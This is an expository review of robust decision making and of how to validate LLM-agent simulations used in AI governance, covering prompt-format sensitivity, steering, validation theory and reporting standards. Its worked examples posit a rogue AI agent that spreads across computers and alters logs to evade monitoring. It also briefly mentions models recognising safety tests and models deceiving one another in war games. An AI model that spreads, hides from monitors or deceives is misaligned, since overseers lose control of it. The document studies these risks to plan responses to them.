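Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the full process of robust decision making to an AI law or incident plan. The closest work covers only parts of it. Yuan and colleagues tested whether insurance still raised adoption under 14 variations of their model, but did not use the results to design a better insurance scheme. Barnett and colleagues searched for the combination of policies with the highest score, not for one that would do well under many different assumptions. In a neighbouring field,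 *Prescriptive Analytics-based Robust Decision-making Model for Cyber Disaster Risk Reduction* (2024) applies robust decision making to cyber disasters.

Water planners have used the method for years, including for the Colorado River, so it is practical for large public decisions. They have records of rainfall and river flow to help them choose plausible futures, but AI regulators have much less data to draw on. Researchers have also tested parts of the method in laboratory experiments and workshops, but there is still little evidence on whether organisations that use it make better decisions.

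### Is choosing the futures a forecast?

Critics can object that robust decision making only hides the forecast. By testing doubling times from 1 to 8 hours, the company implies that a doubling time of 10 minutes isn't worth considering. Lempert and colleagues generated 5,000 futures for their final test and discarded more than half because they considered the population figures for 2050 implausible. That was a loose forecast, which allowed the South's population to be anywhere from 7 billion to 15 billion.

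The objection is correct, but deciding that something is plausible requires less knowledge than estimating how likely it is. People who disagree about the probabilities can include every future that any of them takes seriously. The company can also widen the range of futures and see whether its choice changes. If the number of affected systems doubles every half hour from the start, Plan A costs 65,536 units, Plan B costs 36 and Plan C costs 41. Plan C's regret is still only 5, so in this case the company doesn't need to know how likely such a fast spread is.

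The share of futures in which a plan succeeds depends partly on how analysts space those futures, so, as with the 3,125 combinations of developers' thresholds, it isn't the plan's probability of success. If the company spaces its futures evenly by doubling time, from 1 to 8 hours, Plan A is cheaper than Plan B in about 89% of them. If it spaces the same range evenly by doublings per hour, from one-eighth to 1, Plan A is cheaper in only about 50%.

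The company should therefore report which futures would change its decision, including those it left out. If it had excluded the one-hour doubling time, Plan A would have had no regret in any of the three remaining futures and looked like the obvious choice. Anyone who recommends Plan A has to explain why such a fast spread is impossible, or so unlikely that the company can accept a loss of 256 units if it happens.

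## What goes wrong when language models play the people and institutions?

A company can test its plan in thousands of simulations and still be misled if the simulated managers and officials don't behave like real ones. A language model playing these people usually sounds convincing, whether or not it makes the choices they would.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that used interacting LLM-driven agents to represent people. Subjective judgement was the main form of validation in 22 of the papers and the only form in 15. In some, experts, paid online workers or another language model judged whether the behaviour was believable. In others, the researchers argued, without measuring anything, that their results resembled a known social pattern. Most of the 35 papers relied on a single run.

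Believable text is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because people are bad at telling whether a machine wrote something. Measurements often reveal differences that readers miss, such as longer and more polite replies. More importantly, the text may have little to do with the simulation's result. A language model playing one of the five AI developers could write a convincing board memo about safety testing and still stop testing after one rival does, when the real company would wait for three. In a simulation of Reddit that Larooij and Törnberg describe, earlier likes and dislikes influenced agents more strongly than they influence people, which nobody could have discovered by reading the comments one at a time.

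### One persona in two formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested whether results survive changes that should make no difference. In one experiment, two copies of a language model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing.

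The prompt described each player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran each version 30 times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list instead of a paragraph. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the same change altered the cooperation rate by about 1 point.

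A follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, reports that GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points, so random variation between runs can't explain it. A modeller would report that strategic players sustain cooperation or that cooperation collapses, depending on whether they happened to write a paragraph or a list. The experiment doesn't show which result is closer to human behaviour.

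The follow-up also compared games between two copies of a model with games against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and copy the opponent's last move.

| Model | Average change in cooperation against fixed strategies (points) | Change when two copies play each other (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 |
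| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 |

Interaction made the format's effect much larger in three of the four models, probably because one player's defection provokes the other to defect. But interaction can also hide an effect. Changing GPT-5.2's description from a paragraph to a table shifted cooperation by an average of 59 points against the fixed strategies, but by only 1 point when two copies played each other. A modeller who tests agents one at a time could therefore miss a serious problem or find one that disappears in the full simulation.

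### A simulated argument about AI regulation

In the second experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation used a simulated social network for 15 rounds. Active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could write a post, share one, reply or do nothing. The researchers measured how often agents shared or replied to posts from their own side.

In the first paper, this share rose from 46% to 54% when the starting network linked slightly more like-minded agents. Ye and colleagues don't count this as a fault. Real networks differ in the same way, so a claim about echo chambers should specify the kind of network it applies to.

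The format of an agent's profile can change a simulation's results. In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of decisions whether their profiles were lists or prose, but they often chose a different person to share or reply to. Agents with prose profiles kept to their own side less. By the end, they scored 0.194 lower on a measure where 0 means that agents mix as they would by chance and 1 means that they never engage with the other side. In the first paper, moving from the least to the most like-minded starting network had changed this score by only 0.145. One possible cause is that the lists gave each opinion as a number from −2 to 2, while the prose gave it in words.

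The two papers differ on which other settings matter for GPT-5.2. In the first, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making them active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, the reverse was true. The follow-up compared runs with matching seeds, which makes small effects easier to detect, but this doesn't explain why the effect of the longer feed disappeared. The first paper didn't adjust its significance tests for the number of comparisons, so that effect may have been a fluke.

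### Checking agents, interactions and the whole system

Ye and colleagues recommend auditing a simulation at three levels. In a simulation of the five AI developers, auditors would test the agents by varying the language model, the companies' goals and what they remember. They would test the interactions by changing who moves first and whether developers can see one another's decisions, and the system by changing the number of developers, the network between them and the institutions around them. The researchers also recommend rewording or reformatting the prompts while keeping everything else fixed.

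Testing every combination of design choices is impractical. Ye and colleagues list eight aspects of a simulation's design, and trying three options for each, with 30 seeds per combination, would take 196,830 runs. They suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the claim and reporting which remain untested. The study of public and private AI benchmarks did part of this by replacing its simulation's language model with two others and with fixed rules.

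How much checking a simulation needs depends on its use. In this scheme, a claim about a policy's effects needs the most checking and a hypothesis needs the least, though even a hypothesis shouldn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model.

### Too little variety

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) examined 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. It checked whether the agents differed from one another, interacted and remembered earlier events. It also checked whether the prompts avoided steering the agents, whether the purpose of the experiment was hard to guess, and whether the researchers compared the results with data about people. At least 91% of the studies failed one or more of these six checks, and only 14 studies clearly passed them all.

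Most studies met the standard for variety among agents, but that standard required only that agents differ in one kind of attribute, such as occupation or personality.

Zhou and colleagues measured how varying the agents' backgrounds affected an experiment on friendship. According to a theory from social psychology, three people form a stable group if they are all friends, if two are friends with a common enemy, or, in a later version, if they are all enemies. Giving the agents varied backgrounds reduced the share of stable groups by 14 percentage points, so much of the apparent support for the theory had come from using near-identical agents.

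In the model of five developers, too little variety could make an industry look safer than it is. With five independent thresholds drawn at random from 0 to 4, all the developers drop safety testing in 41% of cases. If the developers are copies that share one randomly drawn threshold, they all drop testing when it is 0 and none does otherwise, so they drop it in only 20% of cases. Because the copies act alike, one developer can never drop testing first and lead the others to follow.

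### Groups that the model represents badly

Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models often exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a social group. A model may also portray some groups much more accurately than others.

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, tested this with real comments in English, German and Luxembourgish. They gave small open models a profile of a user and up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, then asked for the next reply. For 650 test users in each language, they measured how much the predicted replies differed in meaning from the real ones, with 0 for no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 0.42 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.58 in Luxembourgish.

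The comparison between languages is rough because the English and German comments came from X and the Luxembourgish ones from a news site, and because the model that measured the distances may also handle Luxembourgish less well. The effect of further training is clearer. Before it, the French model Ministral wrote Luxembourgish comments about three times as long as the real ones. Afterwards, their length was nearly right, but their meaning was slightly further from what the users had written, which someone judging by appearance would have missed.

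A government that simulated a public consultation this way could get a better picture of its English speakers than of its linguistic minorities, even if every comment looked authentic.

### Actors who already know the ending

A model playing a health official in January 2020 may have been trained on thousands of accounts of the pandemic that followed. If the simulated official quickly orders masks, this could reflect good judgement or hindsight. GPT-3.5, for example, had information about some policy outcomes from after its official training cutoff.

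Models can also recognise a famous experiment and produce the textbook result. Zhou and colleagues showed six recent models the instructions from the published studies, and the models correctly identified each study's purpose in 65.2% of cases. The figure for older models in a pilot was 50.8%, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the different selection of studies.

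Recognising an experiment doesn't prove that an agent behaves differently because of it, and the same is true of models that recognise safety tests. In the friendship experiment, though, there is evidence that recognition changed the agents' behaviour. When the prompts listed who liked whom, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of groups were stable. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation and the prompts no longer revealed the theory, only 34.4% were stable. One agent that had befriended two agents who were enemies noticed the tension but kept both friends.

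Human participants can have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that economic theory predicts. An experimenter can recruit people who haven't studied economics, but almost every large language model has been trained on economics textbooks.

Modellers can disguise a historical case by changing its names and details. In WarAgent, a simulation of conflicts between countries, the researchers compared runs with anonymous countries to runs with named ones. A disguise works only if the remaining facts don't identify the case, but removing too many facts may change the decision the actors face.

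### Prompts that give away the result

One study in the audit asked whether simulated people would come to believe fake news. Its prompt told the agents to show confirmation bias by favouring information that fitted their existing beliefs. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment, 56% of agents believed the news with this instruction and 33% without it. Much of the original result therefore came from the instruction.

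The same mistake is easy to make in AI governance. If a modeller tells simulated executives in the prompt that competitive pressure makes companies neglect safety, the modeller can't claim to have discovered that effect. A modeller can legitimately ask what happens when executives care only about profit, if the report states that motive as an assumption.

Zhou and colleagues also had six language models judge whether each study's instructions steered its agents towards the result. On average, the models found steering in about half of the studies, but they disagreed widely. A version of GPT-5.6 judged only 28% of studies free of steering, compared with 73% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On a small sample, the models' agreement with human judges was moderate on average. Steering therefore seems common, but the estimated rate depends heavily on which model judges the studies.

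The researchers reproduced five published experiments that had each broken at least one of the principles, and fixed the faults. In four, the main result became weaker or disappeared. In the fifth, a simulation of how social networks grow, a few agents still attracted far more friends than the rest. The researchers chose experiments with known faults, so four in five is not an estimate of how many results in the field would fail.

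### Simulating decisions about security

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compared simulated people with the results of 15 human studies. Their 30 tests cover attitudes to security and privacy, behaviour, and how the two are related. One behaviour test is based on the finding that people reveal more about themselves on a casual website than on a formal one. All twelve language models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models didn't reliably do better.

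The scores for behaviour need careful reading. If r is the rate of a behaviour in one condition divided by its rate in the other, and r is between 1 and 100, the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

A simulation in which the website's style makes no difference has r = 1 and scores 50. If 70% of agents reveal something on the casual site and 50% on the formal one, r is 1.4 and the score is only 54. The researchers report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests when the prompt asked agents to weigh costs and benefits with limited attention. That requires r to be above 63, which would happen if 64% of agents revealed something in one condition and 1% in the other.

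The formula omits the human study's effect size, so a simulation can score higher by exaggerating the effect. GPT-4 also exaggerated effects when it played participants in survey experiments. A high score on this benchmark shows the agents react in the right direction, but a company deciding how much to spend on clearer privacy warnings also needs to know how strongly its customers will react.

### Could a model play a regulator or a company board?

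Most of this evidence is about members of the public. But regulators and board members make decisions in groups, and they have specialist knowledge, legal duties and careers at stake. Some of the closest comparisons between language models and experts come from military crisis games.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in which individual actions they chose. The discussions the models simulated between team members were implausibly harmonious. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions. A modeller who used these models to compare a cautious board with a reckless one might have found no difference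 only because the descriptions had no effect on the models.

Newer models don't seem to be as excessively harmonious, at least when they play rivals. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. The models tried to deceive one another and reasoned about what their opponents believed. None chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure. The study shows that the models can reason strategically, but it had no human players for comparison, so it doesn't show that they make the decisions real leaders would.

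To test whether a model can play a regulator, researchers could use the method Schwager and colleagues used for social media users. They would give the model the regulator's earlier cases and the file for a new one, then ask it what the regulator did. As with other forecasts, the new decisions should have been made after the model was trained, and the model should beat a simple baseline, such as the regulator's most common response. The test must include cases in which the regulator took no action, because the models in GPS-Bench rarely recognised such cases.

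Researchers could change one fact in a case, such as the size of the company or the number of people harmed, and ask real officials and the model to decide both versions. This would help reveal when a model matches a regulator's usual decisions for the wrong reasons, as it might. A policy simulation depends on how actors respond to changes, so it is more important for the model to react to the right facts than to write like an official.

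Boards are harder to study because they rarely publish their discussions or face the same decision twice. Researchers could ask groups of real directors to decide invented cases, but they would need many groups. If 12 of 20 groups delay the release of a risky AI system, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such groups that would delay is about 36% to 81%. A model that delays in 40% of runs and one that delays in 80% would both fit this result, but they could lead to opposite conclusions about whether companies need regulation.

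### How far the proposed repairs go

Hybrid designs prevent impossible actions, such as a regulator imposing a fine that the law doesn't allow, but they can't ensure that the simulated firms and regulators choose among the permitted actions as real ones would. The insurance simulation was a hybrid, yet its results depended heavily on whether a language model or fixed rules made the firms' choices.

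Building agents from records or interviews addresses the lack of variety and some of the stereotypes. Schwager and colleagues found that a user's earlier comments were a better guide to their replies than a written biography, which added little once a model had been trained on such comments. This training reduced Llama 3.1's average distance from real English replies, but only from 0.42 to 0.40. When someone complained about a pointless meeting, one user replied that it was the story of their life, while the trained model told the person to be grateful for having a job. These were small models, and larger ones may do better.

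Records also describe how people behaved under past conditions. An agent built from a regulator's previous decisions may reproduce those decisions well and still fail to predict how the regulator would use a new power. Interviewers can ask about new situations, but people don't always do what they say they would, and an executive has reasons not to admit that the company would cut its safety testing.

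Repeating a simulation with several language models can reveal that a result depends on one of them, as it did for conditional trust in regulators. Researchers who tested the Prisoner's Dilemma only with DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that switching from a paragraph to a list hardly matters. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than it appears, because they learn from much of the same text. Four models trained on the same account of a famous experiment may all reproduce its result.

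Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on old texts, so that the training data can't include descriptions of later experiments. Such models could help with basic questions about cooperation or conformity, but they would be of little use for simulating an AI company, because a model trained on texts up to 1950 would have no information about AI companies.

The most cautious response is to use these simulations only to generate hypotheses. A simulation might show developers splitting a large training run into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule, and a regulator could then ask engineers whether this is feasible. The idea is worth checking even if the simulated developers are unrealistic. Ye and colleagues accept that LLM-driven agents provide weaker evidence than people do, but point out that researchers already use them to evaluate policies on public health and online platforms.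 They argue that results deserve more weight if they hold when the prompt and model are changed.

Hypotheses from a simulation still take time to investigate. If a regulator has time to investigate only ten loopholes, a list from a simulation may displace a better list from the regulator's own staff. The regulator could compare the two lists by mixing them, hiding where each suggestion came from, and counting how many from each source turn out to be real.

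## What validation can these models honestly claim?

A regulator can take ideas from a simulation without trusting it much, but needs much better evidence before telling the public that a law will prevent half of all AI incidents. For most simulations in AI governance, modelers can claim at most that the code works and that the main results survive some changes in the assumptions. Developers can claim more for a few simulations of deployment, because they have compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Nobody appears to have shown that a simulation can predict the effects of an AI law.

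### Proof and adequacy

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true. They wrote mainly about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those used to plan a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. By "verification" they meant proof of truth, a much stronger claim than that a program does what its designers intended. They accepted that an algorithm may be verifiable, because it is a closed system whose symbols have fixed meanings that no outside event can affect.

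Outside events and missing information can affect whether a model's predictions come true. "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" gives the example of a person who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person goes out because of a death in the family, which the promise, though sincere, didn't allow for. Finding the person at home wouldn't prove that it was raining either, since people also revise papers in good weather. In the same way, a correct prediction doesn't prove the model behind it is correct.

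A simulation of an AI law is open in the same ways. The modeller has to guess how much developers spend on safety testing, someone has to decide what counts as an incident, and a new kind of AI system could change the result. Successful predictions can still confirm a model, meaning they make it more likely to be right. Confirmation is a matter of degree, so Oreskes and colleagues preferred to describe a model's fit to the data as good, fair or poor rather than call the model valid.

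Modellers have long disagreed about what validation can show. Rykiel (1996) cited some who considered it essential, some who considered it impossible, and some who thought tests could only show a model to be wrong. Much of the disagreement disappears under the definition Sargent uses, in which a valid model is accurate enough for its intended use under the conditions where people will use it. A model that predicts to within a factor of two how many computers a rogue AI agent will take over may be good enough for deciding how many engineers to keep on call, but it would probably be too rough for setting an insurance premium.

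Someone has to decide how much accuracy is enough. At Yucca Mountain, analysts wanted models adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this left open whether the regulations were adequate. They also worried that modellers who couldn't meet a standard would replace it with an easier one.

Sargent advises setting the required accuracy before building the model, or soon after starting. He also thinks the model's users or an independent team are usually better placed than its developers to judge its validity. An independent team should preferably check the work during development, because a full review afterwards is expensive. Sargent calls the chance of rejecting a valid model the builder's risk, and the chance of accepting an invalid one the user's risk. When a model informs an AI law, the public shares the user's risk, which is a good reason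 not to let the developers decide whether the model is valid.

### Good fits from wrong models

Suppose a company simulates its response to a rogue AI agent that doubles the number of computers it controls every 20 minutes. In a past incident, staff took 60 minutes to notice the agent and another 20 to get permission to shut it down. By then, it controlled 2^(80/20) = 16 computers. The modeller knows the total time but not how it was divided, and assumes 30 minutes for noticing and 50 for permission. The simulation still reproduces the 16 computers exactly.

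The company then uses the model to test a plan that lets the engineer on duty act without permission. In the simulation, the response takes 30 minutes and the agent reaches about three computers, a fall of 82%. In reality, the response would take 60 minutes and the agent would reach eight, a fall of 50%. The modeller's two mistakes cancelled out in the past incident, but the plan removes only one of them. Oreskes and colleagues warned that modellers often have no way of knowing when errors cancel like this.

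Some hydrologists tried to guard against false confidence by calibrating a model on half of the data and testing it on the other half. The test usually failed, so they adjusted the model again, which made the second half of the data part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues called the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cited a review of five studies that checked the predictions of earlier groundwater models. None of the models had predicted accurately. Such models typically failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions later changed.

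Different mechanisms can also produce the same history. If five developers drop their safety tests one after another, for instance, imitation and pressure from investors may explain it equally well. A standard rule of probability shows how much such a history should change our minds:

new odds = old odds × (P₁ / P₂)

The odds compare imitation with investor pressure as the cause of this history. P₁ is the probability of seeing the history if imitation is the cause, and P₂ is the probability of seeing it if investor pressure is. If both mechanisms reproduce the history perfectly, P₁ / P₂ is 1 and the odds stay the same.

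A modeller can do better by looking for other patterns that are more likely under one mechanism than the other. For example, one developer may have dropped its tests in secret, with no rival following until the news came out. A developer with no outside investors may also have stopped testing, and developers may have followed the rivals they watched most closely. If each of these three observations is three times as likely under imitation as under the other mechanism, the odds in favour of imitation rise from even to 27 to 1, provided the observations are independent. Three measurements of the same decline would count as one. The odds also compare only these two mechanisms, and both could be wrong.

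*Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) drew on work in ecology to turn the use of several patterns into a general strategy for designing and testing agent-based models. In the company's simulation, the total response time was one pattern. Checking the time of the first alarm separately would have exposed the mistake.

Modellers who use language models also need to check how much the agents differ from one another, because a correct average isn't enough. If all five developers have a threshold of 2, none stops testing, even though their average threshold is the same as in the industry where all five stop.

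*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose the numbers in between much less often. Of the 21 studies the paper reviews, 14 compared their agents with evidence about people. All 14 checked average behaviour, but only nine checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those nine found less variation than among people.

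### Seven kinds of evidence

The table orders the evidence for a simulation from weakest to strongest, for someone who wants to use it to forecast.

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert plausibility | People who know the field find the model reasonable | Experts may share a mistake, or fluent text may impress them |
| Sound code | The program does what its designers intended | The design may not resemble the world |
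| Grounded parameters | The inputs come from measurements | The rules that connect them may be wrong |
| Robustness | The result survives reasonable changes | Every version may share the same mistake |
| Reproduction of known patterns | The output resembles what happened before | Another mechanism may fit equally well |
| Prediction of unseen data | The model works on cases that nobody used to build it | It may fail when the rules change |
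| Prediction of an intervention's effect | The model correctly predicts the difference that a policy makes | It may fail for other policies or later AI systems |

The order is only a guide, because the quality of each test matters too. One lucky forecast is weaker evidence than a close match to ten independent patterns. A model can predict well with unrealistic parts, as Babylonian astronomy did. But a few correct predictions are probably luck if the model's code is faulty or its result depends on the layout of a prompt. In one experiment, prompt layout shifted cooperation by 76 percentage points.

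The weaker tests are still worth doing because they take little effort and can rule out a bad model early. Sargent suggests trying extreme conditions. For instance, if the simulated engineer shuts everything down before the agent starts, the agent should take over no computers. Experts can also compare real and simulated records without knowing which is which. If they can reliably tell them apart, the differences they notice may be worth correcting. This is a harder test than asking experts whether the simulation looks reasonable, because they might say yes to be polite.

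### Uncertain inputs and CovidSim

Even a model with sound code and measured inputs can give a wide range of answers. CovidSim, from Imperial College London, simulates people infecting one another at home, work, school and elsewhere. It helped persuade the British government to try to suppress COVID-19 in 2020. In 2021, Dutch, British and Polish researchers tested how much its forecasts depended on inputs that nobody knew exactly.

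The program has 940 inputs, though many played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. With help from the Imperial team, the researchers narrowed these down to 19 influential ones. They gave each a plausible range and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined school and university closures with case isolation, household quarantine and social distancing. They differed in how easily the virus spread and in how many new intensive care cases a week would trigger some of the restrictions.

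To compare the uncertainty that went in with the uncertainty that came out, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

amplification = average variation of outputs / average variation of inputs

This ratio was 0.61 / 0.195, or about 3, in the scenario with earlier restrictions and about 2 in the other. For the scenario with earlier restrictions, Imperial's original report gave 8,700 deaths and the program's current version gave 9,500. When the inputs varied, the average death count was almost double that, and unlikely but possible outcomes were five to six times the original figure.

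Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before isolating cases. An agency with little time could therefore have concentrated on measuring those three.

The wider range still didn't match the actual number of British deaths well in either scenario. Varying the inputs can't correct a missing process or a badly chosen scenario. The Imperial team hadn't claimed that its settings would match deaths over the following months. Its main conclusions were that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, and neither depends on an exact death count.

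Incident response could have the same problem. If staff take between 120 and 160 minutes to stop a rogue agent, and the number of computers it controls doubles every 15 to 25 minutes, it will control between 28 and about 1,600 computers when they stop it. A company that reports only the result for 140 minutes and a doubling time of 20 minutes would give 128, and readers wouldn't know that the number could be more than ten times as high.

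### What the available data allow

Sargent says that modellers usually can't reach very high confidence in a model of a system nobody can observe. They can only explore such a model's behaviour thoroughly and compare it with other models. Deployment is the easiest of the three areas of AI governance to observe, and the effects of a governance regime are the hardest.

Modellers of governance regimes can draw on legislative votes, company filings, lobbying disclosures and surveys of AI use. Most published simulations offer plausibility, working code and some robustness checks as validation. The study of private benchmarks went further than most by replacing its language model with two others and with fixed rules. The insurance study based its losses on a real AI agent's failures at office tasks, but its modellers chose the rules that made insured firms more willing to adopt AI.

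Modellers could now try to reproduce several patterns in how companies responded to a law already in force, such as which ones delayed products, hired compliance staff or left the market. They could then predict the same kinds of response in a state that adopts a similar law later. Predicting the law's effect on the number of incidents would also require good estimates of how many would have happened without it, and these don't exist yet for most AI laws.

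For incident response, public timelines of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face can help set plausible delays, but there are too few to show how often long delays occur. A company can create better data by releasing a harmless program on an isolated network and timing how quickly its staff respond. If it randomly gives half of the teams the authority to shut systems down, it can compare the difference between the two groups with the simulation's prediction. That would be evidence about the intervention's effect, but only in drills, where a shutdown loses no revenue.

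*AgentCity* (2026) simulates the governance of an economy of AI agents, with a program in place of the human who reviews alerts. The program's decision thresholds were set using 30 scenarios with known answers. The paper acknowledges that the program may recover from problems more often than a person working under time pressure, and that nobody has checked it against human judgement on new kinds of attack. It promises to have three people judge 50 randomly chosen alerts and to publish the comparison. If the program agreed with the reviewers on 45 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate would be about 78% to 97%, so even this good result would be consistent with disagreement on about one alert in five.

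OpenAI has used replayed conversations to predict unseen deployment data, with researchers finalising their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results. To test predictions about an intervention, a developer could forecast the effect of a new safeguard, give it to a random half of users and compare the forecast with the measured difference between the two groups. Other deployments have produced much less data. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) simulates a scheme for managing AI agents at three invented healthcare organisations over six months, because no organisation had yet used the scheme. The paper presents its results as an analysis of early adoption and warns against reading them as a long-term forecast.

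### Matching a claim to its evidence

Each of the five purposes of a simulation needs different evidence. The sentences in the last column are examples with invented details.

| Purpose | Evidence it needs | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an outcome | Predictions of unseen data on similar cases, more accurate than a simple baseline | "We expect 30 to 50 incidents next year, and eight of our last ten ranges were right." |
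| Conditional forecast | Correct predictions of what similar interventions changed | "We expect the rule to prevent 10% to 30% of incidents." |
| Explaining a mechanism | Sound code and robustness to show that it could cause a pattern, and several independent patterns to show that it probably did | "Imitation alone could end safety testing," or "Imitation explains this case better than investor pressure does." |
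| Exploring possible futures | Sound code, defensible ranges, robustness, and a check that the conditions for failure are possible | "The plan fails if detection takes over an hour. We don't know how likely that is." |
| Training people | Better performance on a new case than by similar people who didn't practise | "Teams that practised stopped a new kind of attack 15 minutes sooner." |

Suppose the company with the rogue agent uses the recorded alarm times to correct its simulation, then runs a tabletop exercise based on the simulation. The company makes three claims in its report.

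**"This plan halves damage."** This is a conditional forecast, and the company doesn't have the evidence for it. If the plan saves s minutes and the number of computers the agent controls doubles every d minutes, the share of the damage that remains is

2^(−s/d)

Saving 20 minutes halves the damage only if the doubling time, d, is 20 minutes. If d is 40 minutes, the damage falls by 29%, and if d is 10 minutes, it falls by 75%. The engineer might also hesitate to shut down an expensive system without a manager's approval. The company can honestly report that the plan halves the damage if d is 20 minutes and the engineer acts at once. To make the claim without those conditions, it would need results from real incidents or realistic drills, with and without the plan.

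**"This plan fails when spread is hidden."** This claim comes from exploration and needs much less evidence. The engineer acts when the monitoring raises an alarm, so an agent that never triggers one can keep spreading. The company should check that this is possible, but doesn't have to know how likely it is. Its security team could hide a harmless program on an isolated network and see whether the alarm sounds. If the monitoring detects unusual network traffic even after the program has altered the logs, the company should narrow the claim to agents that can also hide their traffic.

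**"The exercise exposed a missing authority."** The players realised that the engineer had the authority to shut down the company's own computers, but that nobody on duty had the authority to disconnect a customer's. The company can check this by reading its contracts and asking the people involved. The accuracy of the simulation hardly matters, because an unrealistic attack could also have led the players to ask who can disconnect a customer. But finding the gap doesn't show that the company now responds better.

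Exercises and exploration therefore need tests of their own. The organisers should find out how many of the suspected gaps were real, whether anyone changed a plan because of them, and whether people performed better later. If an exercise identifies 12 possible gaps and checking confirms five, the company should report both numbers. The university team that simulated its graduation ceremony changed its procedures as a result, but nobody has yet tested them in an emergency. Tests of later performance should use a new scenario, since a team that repeats the old one may just remember the answer.

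### What modellers should report

Readers can judge these claims only if they know what the modellers did. The ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol is a standard format for describing agent-based models. It covers a model's purpose, its agents, the order of events and the starting conditions. In the five-developer model with thresholds from 0 to 4, for example, all five stop testing by round 5 if they act simultaneously, but in round 1 if they act one after another in order of threshold. A description that left out the order of events would mislead a regulator about how much time it has to respond.

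Labelling every important assumption would also help. An assumption is calibrated if the modeller fitted it to data from the system being simulated, anchored if it comes from evidence about something similar, and stipulated if the modeller chose it. The company's detection time might be calibrated to its own logs, the agent's speed anchored to an incident elsewhere, and the engineer's willingness to act stipulated. If a small change in a stipulated value reverses the conclusion, the modeller should report this beside the conclusion, not in an appendix.

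Modellers can also fix their choices in advance. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) proposes a procedure for simulations with LLM-driven agents. Before any run, researchers write down the settings they will try, the checks each run must pass and the number of repetitions. They calibrate a baseline using only runs that pass the checks, then freeze the settings before testing any explanation. The baseline must leave room for the outcome to rise or fall. For example, if all five developers already keep testing in the baseline, no policy can raise that number.

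Under this procedure, researchers would still have to publish the runs that failed and the reasons for excluding them. Suppose a modeller tries 20 versions of a useless policy, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A reader who sees only the successful version can't tell that the modeller tried 20.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the context and limits of an AI audit, because no established standard exists. A similar checklist for simulations could state who paid for the work, who judged its validity, which data the modellers could see and what uses they advise against. This can stop a summary for ministers from omitting the full paper's warnings, though it doesn't make a weak test stronger.

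Current practice is poor. *The Transparency Imperative* (Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 publications on agent-based models built in projects with policymakers, looking for a description of the model, evidence of validation and a written report to the organisation using it. Nearly all (94%) mentioned some validation, even if it was only expert opinion, but just three had all three kinds of documentation. None met a stricter standard that required both public code and a standard description, and didn't count expert opinion as validation. Some projects may have had documents that the publications didn't mention.

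Belfrage and colleagues also argue that modellers should prepare for the EU AI Act to apply to policy simulations. The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions or recommendations. A policy simulation produces both, but an analyst usually supervises it and interprets the results. They expect courts to decide whether this human involvement puts the simulation outside the Act.

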